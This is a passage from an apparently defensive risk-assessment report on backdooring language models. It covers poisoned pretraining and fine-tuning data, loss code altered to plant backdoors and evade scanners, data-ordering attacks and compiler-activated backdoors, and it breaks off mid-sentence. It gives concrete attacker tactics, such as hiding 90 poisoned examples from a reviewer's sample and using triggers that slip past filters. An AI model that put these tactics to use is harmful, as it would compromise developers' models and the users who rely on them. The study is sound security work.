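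They repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset. Raising the learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the required number of poisoned examples from 90 to 20.

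Two studies from 2026 also report success with about 90 poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 (2 percent) gave a success rate above 90 percent with an ordinary English sentence as the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* uses the length of the input as the trigger, so no suspicious word appears. With 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91 percent, and the attack worked on models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

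At the example firm, a contractor who writes 500 of the 50,000 fine-tuning examples controls several times this number. He could mix 90 poisoned examples with 410 clean ones, and a reviewer who drew ten of his examples at random would have about a 14 percent chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones. A reviewer who did see one would still have to recognise it as poisoned just by reading it.

The order of the training data can make an attack fail. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the success rate fell almost to zero. Poisoned examples at the very end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through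 the data, and a firm that shuffles its data spreads them this way.

### What survives later training

The main experiment did not fine-tune its 72 models into assistants, so the 250-document result applies to models as they leave pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already studied the next stage in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1 percent of the data. Then they trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless, first with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers.

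They wrote the poisoned documents as conversations between a user and an assistant. Since the attacker wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a chat, they used the formats of five other models. They tried four aims, each in separate models:

| Aim | Poisoned conversations | Effect after clean fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a trigger | The assistant answers with random characters | Up to 100 percent of triggered answers were gibberish |
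| Repeating the prompt on a trigger | The assistant copies the user's prompt | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Obeying harmful requests on a trigger | The assistant complies | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one side of a comparison, without a trigger | The assistant prefers the attacker's choice | A consistent bias, also on new questions |

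The second aim is a form of leakage, since a prompt can contain private instructions or data. The fourth covered 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. In the factual comparisons, the researchers always promoted the wrong answer.

The failure of the third attack is harder to interpret. The trigger changed the models' behaviour, but it often made them incoherent, which is of little use to someone who wants instructions for a crime. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained for only 5 percent of the usual run, may have been too weak to learn anything as complex as a coherent harmful answer. They also point to earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors did survive safety training. Hubinger's group inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an attacker who can only post text on the web can't do.

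For the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly cut the amount of poisoned data by a factor of ten. The backdoor clearly survived at 0.001 percent of the data, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001 percent. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contain 420,000 tokens, which is between these two amounts, so the experiments don't settle whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive the example firm's fine-tuning.

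Other results suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends on what the later training teaches. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their English-to-German models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero for Pythia. But these examples trained the exact opposite of the backdoor behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't prepare such a set. The later training also directly opposed the planted behaviour in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, where clean DPO on preferences for harmless answers deactivated a backdoor that made the model give harmful ones.

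It is plausible that later training removes the behaviours it happens to contradict and leaves much of the rest. Safety data contain many refusals of harmful requests but little that bears on random characters or the merits of two printers. None of these experiments was designed to test this explanation, and the backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues show that safety training can fail for other reasons. Even so, the explanation gives an assessor a reason to check whether the firm's later training covers the behaviour in question at all.

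### Does a gibberish backdoor matter?

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the 250-document result but objects to drawing large conclusions from it, because producing gibberish is very different from stealing data and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Both points are fair. A gibberish trigger has a few uses, such as stopping models from using a website whose owner has put the trigger on its pages, but most attackers would want more.

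Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that write commands for a computer to run, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can replace the program at any time, the same backdoor can serve different purposes years later.

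They tried two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which can appear in a user's own request without any help from the attacker. The table gives the success rates in percent after all the training, for a single try and for at least one success in 32 tries:

| Parameters | Company path, one try | Company path, 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries |
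|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

The 32-try figure is appropriate when an attacker needs only one success among many users, but the one-try figure is the right one for estimating the risk of a single request. The results also varied a lot between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the company path, the 32-try rate ranged from 24 to 84 percent across three seeds. Without a trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command on the standard command tasks, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

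The form of the poison greatly affected the results. The figures above come from documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that state the rule as if it were a fact about a computer system. When Hu and colleagues instead wrote conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, much as Zhang and colleagues had done, the 32-try rate for the company path at 4 billion parameters fell from 92.7 to 3.2 percent. The failed attack on refusals might therefore have worked better with a different kind of document, but nobody in these studies tested this.

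So the objection about harm is now much weaker, but the more harmful attack required far more text. At 0.1 percent, the poison was about 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string and the largest model, a total of 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more than in the 250 longer documents of the gibberish experiment. The backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 tries, in a single run. Using 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8 percent, so differences at this level are mostly noise.

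For the example firm, 0.1 percent would be about 700,000 such documents. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker placing them through comment sections would have to try more than 500 million pages. Someone who publishes a popular dataset could supply the same number much more easily.

### Larger models and filtered data

The objection about size matters less to the example firm than to a leading laboratory, because the firm's model falls inside the range that Souly and colleagues tested. For larger models, one has to extrapolate, and the trends differ. The number of documents needed for a gibberish backdoor stayed the same up to 13 billion parameters. The agent backdoor grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that repeats prompts, but saw no clear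 pattern for the other attacks.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for biased comparisons. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with 0.1 percent poison and measured how often each model preferred the attacker's brand. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised that rate by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. When the researchers removed the labels that mark the text as a question and an answer, so that it looked more like an ordinary comment, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

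This seems to conflict with the lasting bias that Zhang and colleagues observed in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different fine-tuning data and different amounts of pretraining text, and either difference might explain the conflict. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, or about 166 per parameter for their smallest model and 14 for their largest. An assessor who needs a figure for biased answers should use a wide range, but the evidence for gibberish backdoors in mid-sized models is fairly consistent.

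The other common objection is that filters will remove the injected documents before training. This objection is strongest when the documents contain gibberish. Zhang and colleagues concede that a perplexity filter may catch random characters, and Graf and colleagues found that using a language model to rewrite web pages as cleaner training text removed the gibberish attack. But the same rewriting preserved about two thirds of the false claims in the biased comparisons, which were written in ordinary sentences. Hu and colleagues expect filters to struggle with their documents for the same reason, especially when the trigger is an ordinary file path.

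The poison shown to work in the smallest amount is therefore also the easiest to filter out. Poison that passes filters more easily has so far needed more text or had a weaker effect after fine-tuning. This makes poisoned pretraining data somewhat less worrying, but not the contractor's 90 examples, which can be fluent, on topic and in the right format.

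## Estimating what an altered training program can do to a model's behaviour

A contractor who wants to plant a backdoor through training data has to get poisoned examples past a reviewer. The maintainer of a training library can avoid that review by writing code that creates the examples during the run and never saves them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) built such an attack in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* by changing only the code that computes the loss.

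The assumed attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the kinds of model that people might train. He doesn't know the actual examples or the training settings, and he never sees the training run or the finished model. His code can compute gradients but can't apply them, because the optimizer belongs to another part of the program. It only changes the loss that the optimizer receives, and everything else works as its developers intended.

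Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, sort backdoor attacks into six groups by their point of entry. They conclude that poisoned code requires the weakest assumptions about the attacker's access and could affect the most victims. The claim about access is fair for the data and the model, but the attacker still has to get the code into something the victim runs.

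### A loss with extra terms

For each batch, the altered code computes the ordinary loss as usual. It then copies the batch, adds the trigger to the copies and changes their labels to the ones the attacker wants. For a picture classifier, this might mean switching off one pixel and labelling every copy "hen". The code runs the model on the copies and computes a second loss, which is low when the model obeys the trigger. The attacker can add a third loss that penalises the model for the signs a backdoor scanner looks for. The optimizer receives a weighted sum:

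L_blind = α₀ · L_main + α₁ · L_backdoor + α₂ · L_evasion

The coefficients (α) are hard for the attacker to set. If α₁ is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at its real task and somebody notices. An attacker who runs the training himself can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't, because good values depend on the data and the model. He also never learns how accurate the trained model is, so he can't correct the coefficients after releasing the code.

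Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore let the code choose the coefficients during the run, with a method called the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). The code computes a separate gradient for each loss and looks for the weighted sum with the smallest length:

minimize ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖², with every α at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

A model with two parameters and no evasion loss shows why this helps. Suppose the gradient of the main loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the backdoor loss is (−1, 2), so the two losses pull the first parameter in opposite directions. Equal coefficients give a combined gradient of (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers the backdoor loss but leaves the main loss unchanged. The shortest combination has coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, giving (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against that lowers both losses at the same rate. The gradients will have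 changed by the next batch, but the code can compute new coefficients from them, so it needs no advance knowledge of the data.

MGDA helps the attacker more in some experiments than in others. In one experiment, fixed coefficients of one third each gave 94.5 percent accuracy on the main task and 93 to 94 percent on two backdoor tasks. MGDA, with each gradient scaled by its loss, gave 96.0 percent on the main task and just over 95 percent on both backdoors. The fixed coefficients did nearly as well, but the researchers had picked one third because it worked best in trials, which a blind attacker can't run. When they added a backdoor to an already trained model, MGDA kept main-task accuracy at least 3 percentage points higher than fixed coefficients did.

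### What the altered loss achieved

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on four tasks. The table gives the accuracy in percent, first for a clean model and then for the backdoored one.

| Main task | Behaviour with the trigger | Main accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Answer "hen" if one pixel is off | 69.1 → 68.9 | 0 → 97 |
| Read a two-digit handwritten number | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8 → 96.0 | 1 → 95 |
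| Count the faces in a photograph | Identify four particular people | 87.3 → 86.9 | 4 → 62 |
| Judge whether a film review is positive | Answer "positive" if a certain name appears | 91.4 → 91.3 | 53 → 99 |

Accuracy on the main task barely changes in any row, so an engineer who tests only that task would have no reason to suspect an attack. The photograph model had already trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) when the attack began, and it learned the single-pixel trigger in one more epoch. A nine-pixel trigger took only 1,000 batches.

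The face-counting attack requires more knowledge of the training data than the others, because the attacker must know who will appear in a dataset he has never seen. During training, the code must also identify which of the four people are in each picture. The researchers assume that it could do this by reading the photographs' metadata or running its own recogniser.

The film-review backdoor is the one most relevant to a language model. Its trigger is the name of Ed Wood, reputed to be the worst director of all time. The altered code wrote his name into training reviews and marked them as positive. Once the model is in use, anybody who mentions Ed Wood in a review sets off the backdoor, so the attacker has nothing more to do. A model without the backdoor already classifies 53 percent of such reviews as positive, and the attack raised that share by 46 percentage points.

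The extra losses slow training. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. A backdoor loss raises this to two forward and three backward passes, and adding an evasion loss raises it to three forward and four backward. In an early version of the paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that steps took two to three times as long as normal and that peak memory use was 40 percent higher. Without MGDA, a step took about 1.5 times as long as normal.

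But the code doesn't have to attack from the start. It can wait until the loss falls below a threshold, which suggests that training is nearly over. In the timing test, it was active for only the last 1,000 of about 1.8 million batches, so even a threefold slowdown during those batches would lengthen the run by about 0.1 percent. In the example firm's 140,000 pretraining steps, 1,000 attacked steps at the same slowdown would add 1.4 percent. The experiments don't show whether 1,000 steps would be enough for the attack to work on a model of that size.

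The evasion loss worked against the scanners that the researchers tried. One, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model give the same answer to every picture, and treats a very small pattern as evidence of a backdoor. The altered code ran the same search during training and taught the model to answer correctly in spite of any pattern the search found. Neural Cleanse could no longer tell the backdoored model from a clean one, and accuracy on the main task fell by 0.9 points. But the attacker has to guess in advance which scanner the victim will use.

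Another defence, gradient shaping, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise, so that rare examples have little influence on the model. Settings strong enough to suppress an attack that poisoned 1 percent of the dataset did not stop the altered loss from producing a backdoor that worked on 99 percent of triggered pictures. The defence relies on poisoned examples being rare, but the altered code adds a backdoor loss to every batch.

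In all four tasks, the stored dataset was clean before, during and after the run. An auditor who checked every example by hand would still have approved every backdoored model. A clean dataset is evidence against only data injection, so an assessor should record the state of the training program as a separate finding.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about firms that train on private data, on their own premises, with only trusted administrators. Such a firm has good reason to think that nobody can poison its data, but it probably still runs public code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests of three popular libraries, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value. The projects may have improved since, but an assessor can ask the firm whether any of its own tests would fail if the loss were wrong.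 The assessor also shouldn't lower the estimated risk from a library maintainer just because the maintainer has never seen the firm's data.

### Changing only the order of the examples

An attacker can damage a model without making up any training examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed only which genuine examples the model received and when, and left the loss code alone.

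Order matters because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left behind. Take the one-parameter model y = θx again, with θ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, and two honest examples: x = 2, y = 6 and x = 2, y = 2. If the model trains on y = 6 first, θ ends at 1.48. If it trains on y = 2 first, θ ends at 1.8. Shumailov and colleagues write the result of N such updates as a series, in which g_j is the gradient of batch j at the starting point and H_j is its second derivative, the rate at which that gradient changes:

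θ_end = θ_start − η · Σ g_j + η² · Σ H_j g_k + smaller terms

The last sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j, so unlike the first sum, it depends on the order of the batches. In the example, the first sum takes θ to 1.8 in either order, while the last sum contributes −0.32 when y = 6 comes first and nothing when y = 2 comes first. Ordinary programs shuffle the data, so such differences mostly cancel out over a long run, but the attacker picks an order in which they add up.

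The attacking code can sit anywhere between the disk and the model, for example in the storage system, the operating system or the part of the data loader that fetches batches early, and it doesn't need to touch the model. During the first epoch, it records the examples as they pass and trains a small substitute model on them. After that, it ranks the examples by the substitute's loss and serves them in an order the attacker chose, such as easiest to hardest. The attacker doesn't need to see any more than in the attack on the loss.

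Shumailov and colleagues compared two ways of changing the order of the training data. Reordering changes the sequence of batches but keeps each batch intact, while reshuffling moves individual examples between batches. They tested both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small pictures, and on AG News, a set of news items that a model sorts by topic. The table gives the range of accuracy on new examples, in percent, across four orders.

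| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Batches reordered | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Examples reshuffled between batches | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

These figures come from the best epoch of each run. With reshuffling, the best epoch was the first, when the code was still collecting data. After that, the picture models did little better than random guessing. Reshuffling does more damage because it puts examples with similar losses together, so each batch's gradient is far from the average gradient over the whole dataset. Reordering had no clear effect on the news items.

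A firm would notice a model that guesses at random, and would probably stop the run long before the end. Smaller disturbances are harder to spot. When the researchers ordered the batches of a CIFAR-10 run from low to high loss during the tenth epoch only, the model was still about 3 points less accurate at epoch 100.

They also used honest examples to plant backdoors. The code works out what gradient a batch of triggered pictures would have produced, then looks for a batch of honest pictures with nearly the same gradient:

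minimize ‖g(triggered pictures) − g(honest pictures)‖

The altered program tries 300 random batches and trains on the one whose effect on the model is closest to that of pictures containing the trigger. The model then changes roughly as if it had been trained on such pictures, although none enter the program's batches. This variant can repeat some examples and leave out others, so it changes more than the order, but each example and its label remain genuine.

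On CIFAR-10, with a flag-like trigger that altered 30 percent of the picture, the attack succeeded 91 percent of the time when the code had access to the model's loss and 56 percent when it had only a substitute model. Placing triggered pictures directly in the dataset succeeded 99.7 percent of the time, and chance is about 10 percent. The 56 percent is an average over target categories, with a standard deviation of 20 points. For a trigger made of nine white lines, which altered just as much of the picture, the rate with only a substitute model was 18 percent. So the attack works, but someone who can change the data loader would get a more reliable backdoor by having it insert triggered examples. They might still prefer to use unaltered examples if they expect somebody to inspect the batches as well as the stored data.

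The example firm is a poor target for these attacks during pretraining. The published attack spends one full epoch recording the data before it changes anything, and the firm uses each document only once, so there would be no later epoch to reorder. An attacker could hold back part of the stream and sort it, but would have less data to choose from. The firm's batches are also very large. Averages over a million tokens vary less than averages over 32 pictures, so changing only the order of the batches should achieve little.

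Fine-tuning is more exposed, because it may go through the 50,000 examples several times. Souly and colleagues varied the position of their poisoned examples and found that order matters for language models at this stage too. Someone who controls the data loader could therefore make a contractor's poisoned examples more or less effective.

### Augmentation, starting parameters and model code

Programs that train on pictures usually augment the data by cropping or rotating each picture at random before every use, so that the model doesn't memorise it. In the ordering experiments, the code for the runs with reordered batches replayed the pictures it had recorded, with the same crops and rotations each time. When Shumailov and colleagues instead drew new batches and new augmentations in every epoch, reordering caused a drop of at most 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, rather than about 11 or 12, at the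 batch size used in the table. Much of the apparent effect of reordering may therefore have come from repeating the same augmentations. Reordering caused no drop on the news items in either case, which fits this explanation because they have no crops to repeat.

Code that augments pictures could also add a trigger to them. But it often receives the picture without the label, in which case it can't directly teach the model a wrong answer. It could still choose, from many harmless-looking crops, the ones whose gradients suit the attacker, much as the ordering attack chooses batches. The example firm fine-tunes on text, and its code inserts markers that separate the request from the answer. Someone who changes that code can rewrite both the request and the answer, so they have more freedom than someone who can only crop pictures.

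Training begins from random parameters, often called initial weights, and an attacker can also alter the code that draws them. In a comparison of training attacks, Shumailov and colleagues list work by Grosse and colleagues on adversarial initialisation as an attack that requires knowledge of the model but not of the data, leaves the data unchanged, and has to be fitted to the model. The attacker can, for example, choose values at which many units output zero for every input. The gradients for those units are then zero too, so they never learn. At the example firm this would show up early as a loss that falls too slowly. A backdoor hidden in the starting parameters would have to survive 140,000 updates that do nothing to preserve it, so altering the loss seems a better choice for an attacker who can do that.

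Altering the code for the model's layers gives an attacker more options. Suppose the code contains an extra branch that checks the input for a trigger and, if it finds one, overrides the normal output. If the branch has no adjustable parameters, training can't remove it, even if the firm retrains from scratch on clean data. Loading the saved parameters into a clean copy of the code would remove it. A backdoor planted by an altered loss, however, is in the parameters, so it remains after the firm replaces the code. An assessor therefore needs to know which part of the program was altered before saying what the firm must discard.

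The two attacks can also overlap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the transformers library computed the loss inside each model's own code. In a library built like that, someone who publishes a model with its code can also supply an altered loss, and a firm that has checked its training script line by line may still run it. The 2026 work on secret stealing through model code shows that attackers can use this route against language models, but that attack was designed to capture confidential training data, so the work doesn't measure how well a backdoor planted this way would work.

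### Compilers

A deep-learning compiler translates a model into instructions that run fast on a particular processor. It may merge or reorder calculations to save time, and because computers round numbers, the results can differ slightly from the original model's. Developers generally treat these differences as harmless.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows that compiling a model can be enough to activate a backdoor. The attacker builds a model in which the trigger has no effect, and four backdoor detectors do not flag it. After compilation, the trigger works every time, and the compiled model gives the same answers as the original on clean inputs. The attack works with various combinations of compiler and hardware.

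The experiment uses the official, unaltered compiler. The attacker needs control of the model, so under the definitions used here the attack is model poisoning, not program tampering. It matters to the example firm mainly if the firm starts using other people's models. Testing the saved parameters isn't enough to show how the compiled model will behave, so the firm should test the version it will run. Li and colleagues describe an attack that happens even later, in which malware finds a model's parameters in the computer's memory and rewrites a few of them while the model is in use.

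An attacker who can alter the compiler itself wouldn't need a specially built model. Many training programs also compile the model before the run starts, and an altered compiler could change the loss or the gradients just as an altered library could. The change would be in the compiler's output, so an engineer who read the training script and the libraries would miss it, as with a compromised build system.

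### How far the results apply to a language model

Most of the measurements come from small picture classifiers. Shumailov and colleagues trained standard image networks, and their text model was a simple classifier with a few layers. They report that similar backdoors work on language tasks, but their main backdoor results are on CIFAR-10. The film-review model came closer to a modern system. In the early version of the paper, it used BERT, a pre-trained language model with 112 million parameters, but the researchers froze all of BERT and trained only the layers they added on top. The model only classified reviews as positive or negative. None of these experiments altered the training program of a model that learns to write text.

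The results on injected data help to estimate what an attack on the loss could do. 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. Loss code altered to add one such document to each batch would supply that many within 250 of the example firm's 140,000 steps, and could continue for as long as the attacker liked. The model would learn from these documents in the same way as from any others, so altered loss code could very likely plant at least this backdoor. For behaviour that took far more text to plant, such as making an agent download a program, the attacker would no longer have to find places to post half a million documents, but would still have to write code that generates suitable text without seeing the firm's data.

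Language modelling suits a blind attacker better than image classification does. People use image classifiers for many different purposes, and a trigger that makes a model answer "hen" is useless in a model that sorts X-rays. Nearly all language models are trained to predict the next token, so an attacker who writes a shared loss function knows a good deal about what the victim is doing, even without knowing who the victim is.

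The attack is harder to carry out in large training runs, which often use almost all of their processors' memory. Code that needs 40 percent more could crash the run. The attacker could reduce the memory needed by processing fewer triggered examples in each step or by doing without MGDA, but without MGDA he would have to guess the coefficients. A wrong guess may matter less when the trigger is a string that almost never occurs in ordinary text, since the backdoor and the main task then rarely conflict.

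Later training also offers less protection against an altered training program than against injected data. If the example firm uses the same library for pretraining and fine-tuning, the altered loss applies until the last step of fine-tuning, even on data that contractors wrote honestly and reviewers approved. An assessor should find out which code the fine-tuning stage uses before giving the firm credit for its clean fine-tuning data.

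## Checking whether one attack can do the work of the other

An assessor could use one damage estimate for both data injection and program tampering if each could do everything the other can. Program tampering can nearly always replace data injection, but whether data injection can replace program tampering depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, how many examples he can supply and what kind of model the firm trains.

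### Making the examples inside the program

An altered data loader or loss function can create poisoned examples during training. If these match the examples an attacker would have injected into the data, the optimizer receives the same gradient at every step, so altered code can teach a model any behaviour that injected data can.

The argument assumes, however, that the attacker controls a part of the program that handles the examples, the loss or the gradient. Someone who can only change the learning rate can ruin a training run but can't teach the model to respond to a particular phrase.

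It also assumes that the code can produce the examples. A few lines with a random number generator can produce gibberish. But the 500,000 documents used to plant the backdoor that made an agent download a program total roughly 400 megabytes of text, and nobody could hide that much in a software library. The code could fill in templates instead, but the text would be repetitive and might not work as well. It could also download the documents during the run if the machines can connect to the internet.

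Tampering with the training program works only if the firm runs the altered code. A poisoned document stays in the dataset and can affect any model later trained on it, even with a clean program. So program tampering can replace data injection for a particular run, but not for every model that others train on the same data.

### Moving an average

Two small calculations show why data injection can't always replace program tampering. The average of a list of numbers is the value θ that minimizes the total squared error, Σ(x − θ)², so a program that computes an average is a very simple training program.

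Suppose 1,000 clean points average 0, and a filter rejects any point above 11. An attacker wants to move the average to 1. His best choice is to inject points of exactly 11, and with k of them the average is:

11k / (1,000 + k)

This equals 1 when k is 100. With 10,000 clean points, the attacker needs to inject 1,000. He always needs one injected point for every ten clean ones, or about 9 percent of the combined data, so the firm can force him to inject more points by collecting more clean data.

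Someone who can change the training program needs only one line that adds 1 to the result, and that line works equally well on ten data points and on ten billion.

The filter forces the attacker to supply a fixed share of the points. Without it, a single point with a value of 1,001 would move the average of 1,000 clean points from 0 to 1.

### A trigger that clean data never contain

Now suppose the model has a weight w, and it predicts w for an input with a trigger and 0 for one without it. No clean example contains the trigger. The attacker injects k examples that do, all with the label c.

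Many training programs add a penalty that discourages large weights. If the program minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus p · w², the part of the total that depends on w is:

k(c − w)² + p · w²

The clean examples contribute the same amount whatever w is, so they have no influence on it. The total is lowest at:

w = kc / (k + p)

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula. If p = 10, it takes 90 poisoned examples to bring w to 0.9c, whether the firm has a thousand clean examples or a billion.

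The result changes if the program adds the penalty to the average loss instead of the sum. With n clean examples, the best weight is then:

w = kc / (k + p(n + k))

If s is the poisoned share of the data, this simplifies to w = sc / (s + p), so w again depends on the share, and clean data dilute the attack. The table uses p = 10 for the summed loss and p = 0.01 for the average loss, which give nearly the same weight when there are 1,000 clean examples.

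| Clean examples | Injected points that move the average to 1 | Trigger weight from 90 poisoned examples, summed loss | Trigger weight from 90 poisoned examples, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.90c | 0.89c |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.90c | 0.47c |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.90c | 0.08c |

General degradation resembles moving the average. To make a model worse at ordinary English, an attacker has to counteract all the honest documents written in it, so the more of these there are, the more he has to inject. A backdoor resembles the trigger weight, because the trigger string never occurs in honest documents and they therefore contain no evidence about what should follow it. Only the penalty counteracts the injected examples, so a fixed number of them can be enough if the penalty doesn't grow with the data.

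A language model's training program usually averages the loss over each batch, which might suggest that dilution should return. But the batch doesn't grow with the dataset, and the program takes small steps instead of solving for the best weight. Suppose there is no penalty, and each batch with one poisoned example moves w by a fraction a of the remaining distance to c. Clean batches leave w alone. After k poisoned batches:

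w = c · (1 − (1 − a)^k)

With a = 0.01, 100 poisoned batches bring w to 0.63c and 250 bring it to 0.92c, however many clean batches come between them. A penalty applied at every step would shrink w during the clean batches. A larger dataset would then dilute the poison somewhat, because it would leave longer gaps between poisoned batches.

This is consistent with the experimental finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor that made models of very different sizes output gibberish, but it doesn't prove that language models work this way. They use the same parameters for many purposes rather than a separate weight for each trigger, so unpoisoned text can disturb a backdoor without containing its trigger.

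### Which parameters injected data can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which parameters an attacker can produce by adding data. They call a set of parameters reachable if some poisoned data would make training stop there, which requires the clean and poisoned gradients to cancel:

(1 − λ) · g_clean + λ · g_poison = 0

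Here λ is the poisoned share of the combined data, and each g is an average gradient at the parameters the attacker wants. The calculation with the average satisfies this condition. At θ = 1, the clean points have an average gradient of 2, and a point of 11 has a gradient of −20. Weighted by their shares of the data, these cancel when λ is 1/11, or 100 poisoned points out of 1,100.

If the attacker may use points of any size, he can reach any target in linear regression with any share above zero. Logistic regression, which chooses between two answers, is harder to poison. However extreme an injected example is, its pull towards the target can't exceed about 0.28 on the scale that Lu and colleagues use. The attacker therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples per clean example:

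minimum ratio = (resistance of the clean data) / 0.28

The resistance is the inner product of the target parameters with the clean gradient, and it is easy to compute without training. If it is 0.14, the attacker needs 50 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The limit of 11 on the injected points came from a filter, but this requirement comes from the loss, so it applies even if nobody filters the data.

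The value 0.28 is for two possible answers. For c answers, it becomes the number v that satisfies v · e^v = (c − 1)/e, which grows with c. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would have a v of about 7.8, so the same resistance would give a minimum ratio 28 times lower. For neural networks, the condition is also only necessary, so an attacker below the minimum can't reach the target, but one above it may fail too. The theory is therefore of little use for judging how safe a language model is.

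Lu and colleagues also compared data poisoning with overwriting the parameters directly. They used an existing method to find parameters that damage an image classifier, then created poisoned images meant to reproduce those parameters through ordinary training. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Data and model | Parameters overwritten | 3 poisoned per 100 clean | 100 poisoned per 100 clean | Estimated minimum per 100 clean |
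|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 70.9 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 115 |
| Handwritten digits, small neural network | 24.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet pictures, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 108 |

The last column uses the two-answer formula, which predicted the results better than the minimum Lu and colleagues could prove for these tasks. That minimum is 4 to 11 times lower.

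To match the overwritten parameters, the attacker needs about as many poisoned images as clean ones, which few attackers could supply. But 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones caused between a third and two thirds of the damage. An earlier attack with the same number of images reduced the small network's accuracy by only 1.1 points, so the weakness of published attacks doesn't show that data poisoning is weak in general. Some of the improvement came from images with impossible pixel values. When Lu and colleagues restricted the images to the range of the clean data, the small network's drop in accuracy at 3 poisoned images per 100 shrank from 9.6 to 5.9 points.

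### Turning a false gradient into data

An attacker who controls the training program can give the optimizer any gradient, including one that no example would produce. A small colour picture in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of most neural networks, so an attacker who can only choose pictures has less freedom. Several researchers have asked how much this difference matters.

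Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that under certain conditions it doesn't matter. (In this literature, a Byzantine participant is one who may send anything.) They studied personalized federated learning, in which each user trains a model on his own data and a server keeps a shared one. The system minimizes:

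Σ (user's loss on his own data) + Σ (penalty for the distance between his model and the shared one)

Suppose a dishonest user sends false gradients to the server and thereby moves the shared model to a target of his choice. The theorem says that he could bring it as close as he likes to the same target by training honestly on invented data. The converse also holds. The proof requires that:

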